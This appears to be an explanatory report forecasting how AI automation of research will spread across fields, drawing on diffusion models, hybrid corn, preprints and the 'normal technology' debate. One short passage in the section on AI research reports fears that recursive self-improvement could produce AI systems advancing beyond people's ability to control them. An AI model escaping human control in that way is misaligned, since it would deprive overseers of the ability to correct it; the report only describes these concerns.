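# How unevenly AI automation of research will spread across fields

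## What is being forecast

AI systems now do a growing share of research work, including searching the literature, writing code, proposing hypotheses and proving theorems. How much this speeds up research differs greatly between fields. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written mathematical results in one day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs so far. In other sciences, hypotheses have to wait for experiments. The journalist Peter Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reported a survey in which 41 percent of scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Mathematicians and laboratory scientists both have more from AI than they can deal with, but the mathematicians already have theorems, whereas the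 laboratory scientists' hypotheses still have to be tested.

A forecast of how research automation will spread must cover which fields will speed up first and by how much. The answer depends heavily on whether technical limits or social frictions set the pace. A discipline whose members do all their work at a computer but mostly dislike AI will speed up early if technical limits set the pace, and will be among the last if social frictions do.

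Most of the AI systems in question are built on a language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. With further training, it can answer questions and write prose or code. An agent is a language model with a goal and the tools to pursue it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) explains that, unlike a chatbot, an agent plans how to reach its goal, breaks the job into steps, runs several processes at once and corrects errors along the way. If a biologist wants to merge three datasets, a chatbot can explain how, while an agent can write the script, run it and fix it if it crashes.

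### Capability, adoption, automation, acceleration

People who say that AI is transforming a field may mean any of four things:

1. *Capability:* what an AI system can do when someone gives it a task under good conditions.
2. *Adoption:* how many of a field's researchers use AI in their work, as a share of researchers or of papers.
3. *Automation:* AI carries out a research task with little or no human work on it.
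4. *Acceleration:* how many times faster the field produces results than it would without AI. A value of 1 means no change, and a value of 2 means a year's results in six months.

Acceleration is the quantity most people care about, and it is also the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe the same field in the same year without AI.

It is easy to mistake an AI system's research capability for a speedup in research. A well-known example involves Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's research agent. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before they had published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, with the team's own hypothesis at the top. The result is a striking demonstration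 of capability, even considering that the story comes from the tool's maker, but it did not speed up the research because the team already had the answer.

Adoption is also confused with automation, mostly because surveys measure only whether people use AI. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, separates the two by rating tasks from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. At 1, AI is an occasional convenience for lookups or polishing. At 2 it speeds up parts of the task while a person drives and reviews everything, at 3 it does large chunks under close direction, and at 4 it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. A yes-or-no survey would count every level from 1 upwards as a "yes". Epoch AI's staff assigned the ratings by judgement and call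 them quite subjective, so the scale is more useful for distinguishing adoption from automation than for its exact scores. The October mathematics release belongs near the top of the scale because, by OpenAI's account, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

### An invented laboratory

Imagine a laboratory of ten people who study how soil bacteria resist antibiotics. One project takes them 40 weeks. They spend 10 weeks at their desks, reading, planning, analysing and writing, and the other 30 growing bacteria in incubators and measuring them.

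In the first year, capability jumps when a new model comes out that can analyse the laboratory's data as well as its best statistician can. Adoption is zero because the university has not approved the purchase and the head of the laboratory does not trust the model.

By the second year everyone in the laboratory has an AI subscription, which they use to tidy their English and look up commands they have forgotten. A survey would show 100 percent adoption, yet AI carries out none of the research tasks. The laboratory is at 1 on Epoch AI's scale.

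In the third year an agent takes over the desk work. The researchers hand it their raw measurements in the evening and find an analysis, a set of figures and a draft in the morning. The desk work shrinks from ten weeks to one, so a project takes 31 weeks instead of 40. That looks like an acceleration of 40/31, or about 1.3. Even if the desk work took no time at all, the acceleration could not exceed 40/30, or about 1.33.

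An acceleration of 1.3 is probably too high, because this laboratory has always kept its incubators full. While the team writes up one project, the bacteria for the next are already growing. Faster desk work gets each paper out nine weeks earlier but doesn't free any incubator space, so the laboratory finishes as many projects a year as before and its acceleration stays at 1. The researchers have spare time and an agent that is good at hypotheses, so they build up a long list of experiments they have no incubator space to run.

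The four quantities need not rise in order. Suppose one in four of the laboratory's projects used to succeed, and AI advice on which ones to try raises this to one in two. The laboratory now gets twice the results from the same incubators, although people still do every task themselves. There is a little evidence that AI can help in this way. Gary Peltz at Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Peltz chose two candidates and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's choices helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the fibrosis. Five drugs are a tiny sample, and Google DeepMind could choose which results to publicize. Still, a forecaster who counts only the hours that AI saves would miss gains of this kind.

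A forecast for a whole field also depends on what counts as a result. Mathematics accelerated enormously in 2026 if every correct proof counts, but the gain so far is much smaller if a proof counts only once people understand it and can build on it. Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in the October papers, some of them practical, once they had understood them. If AI does the understanding and applying as well, the forecast no longer has to account for the slow human step.

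The gap between automation and acceleration also appears in accounts of real AI use. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* says that two biomedical research agents did in hours the reading and data interpretation that would take a team weeks or months, but that AI is visible everywhere "except in the productivity statistics". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes steep rises in how much its researchers use agents, how much code they write and how many experiments they run, but warns that overall progress will probably not speed up as much. This caution carries some weight because OpenAI has a commercial interest in advertising its own speed.

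### Why fields might differ

The possible causes of unevenness fall into four groups: the nature of the work, formal rules, disciplinary norms, and competition.

The nature of the work covers what tasks a field consists of and, above all, how hard it is to verify that a result is right. Mihai Codreanu, an economist at Google and a lead author of the study behind the backlog survey, told Hall that formal rules are enough to check a mathematical proof. Checking a prediction about what a protein does requires making the protein in a laboratory and testing it in a living system, and a change of attitude would not make the cells grow faster.

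Formal rules come from journals, funders, universities and preprint servers, the sites where researchers post papers before peer review. For example, many organisations forbid their peer reviewers to use AI. Google DeepMind adds that reviewers widely use it in secret. Surveys may therefore undercount AI use, since a ban may change what people admit to more than what they do.

Disciplinary norms are a field's unwritten or collectively declared standards for what counts as good or creditable work. After the October release, a group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI and objected that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson points out that the group does not speak for mathematicians as a whole, and it has no power to forbid anything. But if enough hiring committees shared its view, a young mathematician would hesitate to list an AI proof on a job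 application.

Competition puts pressure on rules and norms that limit AI use. A researcher who abstains from AI may lose priority, grants or customers to one who does not. In his answer to the Association, Aaronson similarly argues that nobody can enforce restraint once everyone with a subscription has the same capabilities.

Rules, norms and a shortage of money are all adoption frictions, meaning things other than the AI's ability that delay its use. Google DeepMind expects laboratories' total spending on agents to rise even as the price of a given capability falls, because the agents will take on longer and harder tasks. The adoption figures do not show whether a laboratory avoids agents because it cannot afford them or because it objects to them.

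These causes act at different steps. Rules, norms and budgets mostly slow the step from capability to adoption. They can also slow the step to full automation, for example if a journal requires a person to redo every calculation. Slow experiments and costly verification mostly limit the step from automation to acceleration. Competition could remove much of the friction fairly quickly. It could also lead labs to buy more incubators, but it can do little about how fast bacteria grow.

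Some of what looks like stubbornness is a sensible response to the work itself, so the sorting is not exact. Vivek Natarajan, one of the leads on Co-Scientist, says that a single hallucinated claim (a plausible statement the model made up) on page 10 can invalidate a whole output. A biologist who might need months in the laboratory to find that claim has a better reason for distrust than a programmer whose tests fail within a minute. This distrust should fade as verification gets easier, but objections about who deserves credit for a discovery might well outlast it.

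### Why AI research matters most

AI R&D is research and engineering that aims to make AI systems better. Epoch AI divides it into six kinds of work: deciding what to pursue, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. Every other field uses the AI systems that this work produces, so an error in the forecast for AI R&D affects the forecasts for all of them, while an error about entomology affects only entomology. If AI makes AI R&D twice as fast, a model that every field would have received in two years arrives in about one.

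The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors, which then do the same. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear this could set off an "intelligence explosion", with AI systems rapidly advancing beyond people's ability to control them. Epoch AI wants a direct measure of how far AI R&D is automated because many experts think full automation would massively speed up AI progress. OpenAI is working toward an automated AI researcher but acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

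It is unclear how strong this loop will be. AI R&D needs no incubators, and software can check much of its output. But some of its experiments need a great deal of computing power, and OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks that limit the whole process.

Faster AI R&D would not speed up all fields equally. In the invented laboratory, getting next year's model this year would improve the analysis and perhaps the choice of experiments, but a culture would still take 30 weeks. In mathematics, researchers could use the same model on the next proof immediately. A burst of progress in AI could therefore widen the gap between fields, at least until robots or simulations take over much of the laboratory work.

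### Research automation in December 2026

By the end of 2026 automation had gone furthest in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where AI systems were settling questions that had been open for decades. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) recounts the most famous case: in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Inside the AI companies, agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities and often stepped in. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents were good at monitoring the training of new models but failed at most of the complex coding needed to run finished ones. In the laboratory sciences, Chemistry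 World's *Could AI research assistants speed up scientific discovery?* describes agents such as Co-Scientist and Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, that could generate hypotheses, design experiments and analyse data. People still did most of the physical experiments. The Stanford data scientist James Zou, who has built virtual laboratories out of AI agents, told Hall that the physical experiments open to automation were mostly in chemistry, and that anything involving animals was much harder.

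## How fast earlier tools spread, and whether AI will follow them

Most new tools spread slowly at first, then many people adopt them within a short time, and the last holdouts follow late or never. Plotting the share of potential users who have adopted a tool against time therefore usually gives an S-shaped diffusion curve. Economists have fitted such curves to the spread of seeds, machines and computers, and forecasters can use them to estimate how long AI will take to get from capability to adoption. But some tools took a few years to spread and others took a generation, so the estimate depends heavily on which of them AI resembles.

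### The logistic curve

The usual formula for the S is the logistic curve:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here P(t) is the share of potential users who have the tool in year t. K is the ceiling, the share who will ever use it. A program that only helps people who study proteins might have a ceiling of 30 percent of biologists. The number b sets the speed of adoption, and a sets the start date. A larger a moves the whole curve earlier without changing its shape. Adoption reaches half its ceiling when a + bt is zero.

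The main climb, from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling, takes about 4.4/b years, so its length depends only on b. At 10 percent, 1 + e^(−(a + bt)) equals 10, so a + bt is −ln 9, or about −2.2. At 90 percent, a + bt is about +2.2. It grows by about 4.4 between those points, at a rate of b per year.

Iowa's farmers switched quickly to hybrid corn, a higher-yielding kind of seed. According to Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, hybrids covered 0.7 percent of the state's corn acreage in 1933 and 99.5 percent in 1943. A logistic curve through those two points, with a ceiling of 100 percent, has a growth rate b of about 1.02 and takes 4.3 years to climb from 10 to 90 percent. Antiseptic surgery spread more slowly, taking a full generation to catch on after Joseph Lister recommended it, according to Legal Evolution's *Fast versus slow innovations* (2017). If that means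 22 years for the same climb, b was 0.2. In the early years, adoption grows by a factor of almost 2.8 a year with Iowa's b, but only 1.2 with the surgeons'.

Early data are of very little use for estimating the ceiling, the share of a field's researchers who will eventually use a tool. Suppose 2 percent use it now and b is 0.5. Four years later, the share will be 13 percent if all the field's researchers will eventually use the tool, and 12 percent if only half will. Few surveys are precise enough to distinguish the two reliably.

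### Independent adopters and imitators

In the logistic model, the number of new users depends on how many people already have the tool. If nobody has it, nobody ever gets it. The marketing scholar Frank Bass fixed this in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) by separating people who adopt on their own from people who copy others. If F is the share of eventual users who already have the tool, then

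dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The last bracket is the share of eventual users who have not adopted yet. The number p is the rate at which they adopt independently, for example because they saw an advertisement or have a problem to solve. The number q measures imitation, which gets stronger as F rises. If p is zero, the equation is the logistic curve with b = q.

With p = 0.03 and q = 0.4, adoption starts at a rate of 3 percent a year among eventual users who don't yet have the tool. That rate rises to 23 percent by the time half of the eventual users have it, which takes about 6.4 years. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, growth is fastest at the start, so adoption doesn't follow an S-curve, and the tool reaches half of its eventual users in about 2.1 years.

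Bass's model helps interpret the often-repeated fact that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 100 million users in about two months. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it had apparently reached only 200 million a year later. They think the first rush consisted of curious people who will try any app with enough buzz. In Bass's terms, ChatGPT had a high p among these people, and everyone else needed more time or a better reason to use it.

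The split between p and q matters for research because researchers can imitate only what they see their colleagues do. If a field's researchers use AI in secret, as many peer reviewers do, others cannot copy them, and q is lower than it would be with open use.

The shape of an adoption curve isn't enough to identify its cause. The economist Edwin Mansfield derived the logistic curve from a model of contagion, in which people switch when enough of their neighbours have. According to Sutch, the economic historian Paul David objected that many other models fit the same data. A falling price or a product that improves every year could produce an S-shaped curve without any imitation. To find out what determines the speed of adoption, researchers have to compare places or groups where it differed.

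### Hybrid corn

The classic comparison of this kind is about hybrid corn, which comes from crossing separately inbred lines and yields more than the older varieties that farmers left to the wind to pollinate. The economist Zvi Griliches wanted to know why some parts of the United States switched to it much earlier and faster than others. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), he fitted a logistic curve to each state and to smaller crop-reporting districts, which reduced the differences between places to three numbers: start date, speed and ceiling. The curves account for at least 98 percent of the variation (an R-squared of 0.98 or more), according to AcaWiki's *Hybrid corn*.

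Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, attributes most of the variation in all three numbers to profit. The start date depended on the seed producers. Breeders had to develop new hybrids for each region, because a hybrid that thrives in Iowa may do badly in Alabama, where the growing season and pests are different. Companies went first to the regions where they could sell the most seed. Parts of Iowa had planted 10 percent of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, whereas parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that share only after 1948. Griliches warns against blaming southern farmers for the delay, because good hybrids for the South hardly existed before the mid-1940s.

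Once the seed was on sale, how fast farmers adopted it depended on how much they stood to gain. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 percent more almost everywhere, but a 15 percent gain added 7.5 bushels to an acre that yielded 50 and only 3 to an acre that yielded 20. Farmers on good land earned more by switching, and they could also see the difference sooner. Even there, almost nobody planted a whole farm with hybrids the first time.

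The share of acreage that hybrid corn eventually reached also depended on profit. By 1959 hybrids covered close to 100 percent of the corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, they had levelled off at 30 to 60 percent because they were profitable only on irrigated or better land.

Griliches also tried to use social variables such as living standards to explain the differences between states, but failed. He thought personality and education might explain which farmer in a county switches first, but that their effects average out over a region. However, he admitted that poverty and poor corn were so closely correlated that it was hard to tell an economic cause from a social one.

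Sutch disputes part of this story. None of the sources behind Griliches's yield advantage covered the years of early adoption, from 1932 to 1936. In Iowa's field trials from 1926 to 1940, Sutch found that the hybrids out-yielded the old varieties in nearly all of 166 comparisons. But higher yields don't always mean higher profits, particularly when farmers can no longer save their own seed, and Sutch sees no clear economic advantage as late as the 1936 planting. He credits the early adoption to a propaganda campaign by the Department of Agriculture. The department's head, Henry Wallace, had founded the leading hybrid seed company and still had money in it. More farmers then switched to hybrids because one of them withstood the droughts of 1934 and 1936 unusually well.

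Both accounts could be largely right. A campaign and a drought can explain why Iowans adopted the seed when they did, while profit explains why Iowa outpaced Alabama over the next twenty years. Sutch's account should still worry anyone who forecasts AI adoption from its measured benefits, since AI companies also supply much of the evidence that their products work. His account also includes the seed's continued improvement, which a fixed curve leaves out. A farmer who rejected the seed in 1936 and bought it in 1943 was judging two different products. Griliches himself was not entirely happy that his curve made adoption depend on time, and had tried a version in which it depended directly on profitability.

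Hybrid corn went from 0.1 percent of American corn acreage in 1933 to 96.3 percent in 1960. That took 27 years, although the same kind of change took only ten in Iowa. The national curve is more gradual because it combines many steep local curves that began at different times. A curve for AI use across science as a whole would likewise be more gradual than the curve for almost any single field.

### Countries, universities and a games sensor

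Corn seed is cheap, and a farmer can try it on one field. Technologies that need power stations or railway tracks before anyone can use them have generally taken longer to spread. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, followed 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated when each country had adopted each technology from how its use there changed over time. On average, adoption came 45 years after invention. Differences in when countries adopted the technologies accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in their income per person.

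The average of 45 years is a poor guide to AI, though, because newer technologies arrived much faster than old ones, probably partly because they had more to build on. A country that wanted railways had to lay track, but the early internet ran over existing telephone lines. AI has even more to build on, as nearly every researcher in a rich country already has a computer and an internet connection. Mansfield's study of industrial machines, which Griliches cites, similarly found that innovations such as diesel locomotives and mining machines spread faster among firms when they were more profitable and slower when they needed a large initial investment.

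Studies of research tools are more relevant here. One of the best concerns Bitnet, a network that began in 1981 and let American universities exchange email and files. *Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2008) matched the dates on which universities joined with papers in seven top engineering journals. Collaboration between universities rose by about 40 percent on average after they connected. Middle-ranked universities gained the most, largely by working more with top-ranked ones. Engineers could not adopt Bitnet on their own. Their university had to pay for a leased line to an institution already on the network, and the connection was of little use until the colleagues they wanted to work with were connected too.

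Technology, by contrast, was never the obstacle for preprint servers. In 1991, physicists got the server that became arXiv. Particle physicists had been mailing each other paper copies of their drafts for decades, so the server only changed how they shared them. Biologists got bioRxiv 22 years later, in 2013, although the same kind of software would have worked for them. It then grew quickly. *Tracking the Popularity and Outcomes of All bioRxiv Preprints* (Richard Abdill and Ran Blekhman, 2019) counted 37,648 preprints on bioRxiv in its first five years, including more than 2,100 in October 2018 alone.

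Biologists tried preprints before physicists had a preprint server. *The Prehistory of Biology Preprints* (Cobb, 2017) describes how the US National Institutes of Health began circulating drafts by post in 1961. More than 3,600 researchers took part and produced over 2,500 documents. The scheme had collapsed by 1967 because journals refused to publish papers that had already circulated. How fast preprints spread in biology depended on what journals allowed and what authors were used to.

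The Kinect is at the other extreme. Microsoft launched this motion sensor, priced at about $150, in November 2010 for playing video games without a controller. Within days, hobbyists had written free software that let an ordinary computer read its data. This gave researchers a cheap way to track movement, which had previously required costly equipment and specialist skills. Jeffrey Furman and Florenta Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, used this unexpected development as a natural experiment in computer science and electrical engineering. Researchers produced more after the launch, and their topics ranged further from their earlier work. The effect was stronger among those who had never published on motion sensing.

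Furman and Teodoridis measured research output, so their study gives no diffusion curve for the Kinect. It does show that the new tool changed what researchers did within a few years. The Kinect was cheap, plugged into equipment they already owned, and did a job they already wanted done. They didn't need to ask their university or a journal for permission, or find a specialist to work with.

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, seems to have had similar advantages. *This Time Is Different* (2026) compares it with two earlier waves of AI in a sample of 4.8 million papers published from 1950 to 2024. Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks to find patterns in data, and older language-processing software both spread gradually. They also stayed concentrated in fields with close ties to computer science, because most other researchers needed an expert partner to use them.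 Generative AI spread within months and much more evenly. Teams using it were also smaller than those using the older methods, which is consistent with the tool replacing some of the outside expertise.

A mention of AI in a paper may reflect months of work or ten minutes, so the study shows that scientists adopted AI quickly, but it doesn't show how quickly AI automated research. The study also ends in 2024, before agents could do much research. But because it compares science with itself, it is better evidence about ease of use than comparisons with steam engines are.

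A tool that requires many changes of routine can spread more slowly than one that requires a single change, even when the stakes are high. In the nineteenth century, ether spread quickly as an anaesthetic, while antiseptic methods took a generation even though they saved lives. Legal Evolution, which draws on an essay by the surgeon Atul Gawande, attributes the difference to how hard antisepsis was to try. Surgeons had to wash their hands, sterilize their instruments, stop reusing sponges, and change gowns and gloves after every operation.

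### The argument for slow spread

The best-known argument that AI will take decades to transform the world is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. By "normal" they mean that AI will go through the same stages as other technologies, and that people and institutions will limit how fast it gets through the last ones. They don't mean that AI is minor, since their main comparison is with electricity.

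They distinguish four stages. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as language models. *Innovation* turns those methods into products. *Adoption* is when a person, team or firm decides to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider social process in which use grows and organisations, laws and norms adjust to it. In a talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan gives a different measure for each stage: benchmarks for invention, trials of how much a product helps its users for innovation, surveys for adoption, and economic statistics for diffusion. The speed of diffusion therefore shouldn't be inferred from the speed of invention.

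A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish this deployment from diffusion, which depends on how many people use the model, for how long and for what. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on a given day. Even among paying customers, the share was under 7 percent, according to O'Reilly. These figures predate the recent growth in the use of agents, but the distinction between deployment and diffusion still holds.

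Kapoor and Narayanan think AI use lags decades behind invention in areas where mistakes are dangerous. They collected about 50 systems that predict how individuals will behave, for example whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods fail in ways that are hard to anticipate. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who has yet to make a diagnosis.

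Slow adoption can also slow invention. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours because it could play against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because engineers had to collect experience on real roads and could not safely put many cars on them until the software improved. Kapoor and Narayanan expect similarly slow progress in scientific knowledge that requires experiments on people or organisations. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also unwritten, so AI developers may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each workplace.

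Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric dynamos were everywhere "but in the productivity statistics", a phrase that sceptics now apply to AI. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains that factory owners who simply replaced the steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The main benefit came from running machines only when someone needed them, which required changing the building and the production process. Owners even had to change how they recruited, trained and paid workers, because workers had more autonomy in the new factories. Devine (1983) found that engineers and entrepreneurs of the time agreed that electric drive saved energy, but that better factory organisation mattered more.

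Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and they say that a new breakthrough should not make anyone less confident in their view. They include recursive self-improvement in this, because the bottlenecks they have in mind lie outside the AI system, but they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens.

### The hired expert

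The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that firms had not used AI throughout the economy because it could not yet do most of the work. He calls the explanation that new technology simply spreads slowly "cope".

Patel's argument starts from the fact that companies hire people all the time. Patel quotes the writer Steven Byrnes, who argues that skilled and enterprising immigrants join an economy immediately, and that an AI as capable as they are could do whatever they do. Unlike a person, it could read a company's messages and documents within minutes and share what other copies had learned there. Hiring people is risky because employers find it hard to tell who is good, but a company that had already vetted one copy of an AI could simply start another. Such an AI would therefore spread very quickly. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars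 a year, and Patel put the AI companies' revenue about four orders of magnitude below what an equivalent workforce could command, so by this argument the AI of 2025 was not equivalent to those workers.

Patel thinks the missing ability was learning on the job. He gives the example of a biologist who mentioned at dinner that part of her work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained for it. That may be true, but other laboratories prepare their slides differently, and it isn't worth training a new model for every small task in every laboratory, whereas a human assistant can learn such tasks from a few corrections.

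Others challenge the comparison with electricity more directly. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, which is largely sympathetic to Kapoor and Narayanan, raises the possibility that AI will adapt itself to the job, whereas earlier technologies forced people to reorganize their work. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is a normal technology, because a technology can start gradually and still turn out to be unlike its predecessors.

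Neither side thought the models of 2025 were about to replace most workers, so they disagreed less about that year than it seems. They disagree about how fast AI will spread once it can do the work. Patel expects rapid adoption, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect it to be gradual.

### Which old delays apply to software

One way to test both arguments is to check whether each historical delay would also slow an agent that works on a researcher's existing computer, with the programs already on it.

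| Case | Main cause of the delay | Would such an agent face it? |
|---|---|---|
| Electric factories | New buildings, production processes and pay | Hardly at a desk, but yes if it is to run a laboratory |
| Hybrid corn | Breeding seed for each region, and doubts about the gain | Partly, until it can do the field's own tasks reliably |
| Antiseptic surgery | Many new steps in every operation | Only if people have to check each step of its work |
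| Bitnet | Universities had to pay for a line | Little, apart from approval and budgets |
| Biology preprints | Journal rules and authors' habits | Yes |
| Self-driving cars | Dangerous errors and slow testing on roads | Yes, where errors are costly and hard to spot |

The longest historical delays came mostly from rebuilding things, and the hired-expert argument is strongest for this kind of delay. An agent can open the same statistics program as a postdoc and write the same kind of file. The soil bacteria laboratory in the previous section handed its analysis to an agent without moving any incubators. To hand over the experiments as well, it would need robots, new benches and probably a new building, and the comparison with electric factories would apply again. A 40-year wait is therefore unlikely in fields that work at computers, but automating part of the work in laboratory fields might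 take a long time.

The corn data also support Patel. For each locality, Griliches compared the year in which hybrids first clearly out-yielded the old varieties with the year in which farmers reached 10 percent adoption. The rankings of localities by these two dates had a correlation of 0.93. Farmers in Georgia seemed slow to adopt hybrids, but they began to switch when seed that worked there went on sale. Much apparently slow diffusion may likewise occur because a tool is not yet good enough for its intended users. For AI, this means measuring adoption in each field from when agents can do that field's work reliably, rather than from ChatGPT's release.

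But slow uptake doesn't always show that a tool lacks ability. Antisepsis worked, and surgeons neglected it anyway. Biologists could have had a preprint server in the 1990s but didn't. Even the comparison with immigrants supports Patel less than it seems to, because a foreign surgeon with twenty years of experience cannot operate in the week of arrival. Licensing boards require exams and hospitals require references because nobody can see competence at a glance. A hospital also can't sue or dismiss an AI as it could a person, and when one copy of a model makes a mistake, every other copy may repeat it.

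Reasoning models in ChatGPT support both sides of the debate over whether AI will spread as slowly as earlier tools. Users at first had to select these models from a menu, and hardly anyone did, so even a trivial step was a real obstacle to adoption. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to a reasoning model automatically when a question seemed to need it, and use rose dramatically. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that people did not change their habits, but a software update made that unnecessary, which was not an option for factory owners in 1900.

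Delays that a better product can remove, such as training, awkward interfaces and the need for a specialist partner, will probably shrink to months or a few years. Waiting for somebody else's permission or for evidence from the real world can take much longer, and a more capable model may do little to shorten that wait, though competition might.

Research also differs from farming because outsiders can now produce a field's results, while a diffusion curve counts only the field's own members. OpenAI ran the agents that produced its mathematical results of October 2026, so no mathematics department had to adopt anything. Most new theorems could come from AI even if mathematicians never used it themselves. An adoption curve would then be a poor measure of how fast mathematics was advancing.

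### Tools that left no curve

All of these comparisons suffer from selection bias. Researchers rarely fit diffusion curves to tools that disappeared within a few years, so the well-known curves describe successes almost entirely. Comin and Hobijn's 15 technologies include the telephone and the car but none of the inventions that were expected to replace them. Second Thoughts mentions the Segway scooter, virtual reality and 3D printing, which have so far mostly failed to live up to their great hype. Fast early growth doesn't guarantee lasting success either. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the social network Threads at first grew at least as fast as ChatGPT but then became something of a disappointment.

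Research tools can also fail. A history of preprints that starts with physicists in 1991 shows steady success, but it leaves out a 1960s preprint scheme that 3,600 biologists joined and that later failed. A 1965 forecast based on the scheme's first few years of adoption would have been completely wrong, even if the statistics were sound.

The selection may also favor slow inventions. Economists like puzzles, and a valuable invention that takes 40 years to deliver its benefits is more puzzling than one that everybody buys at once. Electric factories may be famous partly because their benefits took so long to arrive.

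So many researchers already use AI that its outright failure is no longer a serious possibility, but any particular AI tool is still quite likely to fail. A laboratory that builds its work around one hypothesis-generating agent could find in two years that the product is gone, or that a general-purpose model does the same job better. That risk gives careful researchers a good reason to wait, so a field full of them will have a lower b.

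## How far AI has spread in each field

Drawing a diffusion curve for AI in a field requires measuring what share of its researchers or papers use AI, and estimates of that share vary widely. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of the scientists surveyed use some form of AI every day. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only 1.5 percent of publications in 2024 used a large pretrained AI model. Two years of rapid growth explain part of the gap, but more of it probably comes from counting different things.

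### Papers, logs and questionnaires

Adoption can be measured by classifying papers, analysing AI companies' usage logs, or surveying researchers, and the three methods can give different but correct results for the same laboratory. In the second year of the invented soil bacteria laboratory, everyone used AI to tidy their English and look up commands. A survey would put adoption at 100 percent. The AI company's logs would show many messages about writing and a few about code. Someone classifying the laboratory's papers would find no AI use, because researchers don't list grammar checks in their methods sections.

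Papers cover every field and go back decades, and the total number of papers is known, so the share that use AI is easy to calculate. They also filter out trivial uses. Trišović and colleagues point out that journals expect authors to report whatever others need to interpret and replicate a result, so a model that appears in a paper probably mattered to the work. But papers miss everything authors leave out, and they appear long after the research.

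A company's usage logs record what people did, without relying on their memory or candor, and are available almost immediately. However, the company has no record of chemists who use a rival product or no AI at all, so it cannot calculate what share of chemists have adopted AI. It also has to guess which users are scientists. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) counts nearly 1.3 million people a week who discuss advanced science and mathematics with ChatGPT. Weekly messages on these topics rose from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million during 2025, but some of the senders were presumably students.

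Surveys can reach people who don't use AI and can detect use that leaves no trace in a paper. But enthusiasts may be more likely to answer, respondents may hide uses their journal forbids, and most samples are too small to compare fields. CSTEPS's *How Are Academic Scientists Using AI in Teaching and Research?* describes a nationally representative survey of 232 science and engineering faculty at American universities. If half of them use AI for some task, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. If they were split evenly among seven fields, it would grow to about 17 points for each field, which would hide all but the largest differences. Ithaka S+R's *Adoption of Generative AI by Academic Biomedical Researchers* avoids this problem by surveying a single area, but it provides no comparison with other fields.

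### AI as a research method

The broadest field-by-field figures come from *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026), which covers more than 227 million articles, books, dissertations and preprints from 1960 to 2024, drawn from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. A language model copied out the sentences in each abstract that described the study's methods, listed the methods, and labelled each one as AI or not. To check the labels, people read 911 abstracts, with three readers for each. When the model reported an AI method, the readers agreed 83 percent of the time, and the model found 96 percent of the AI methods that the readers found.

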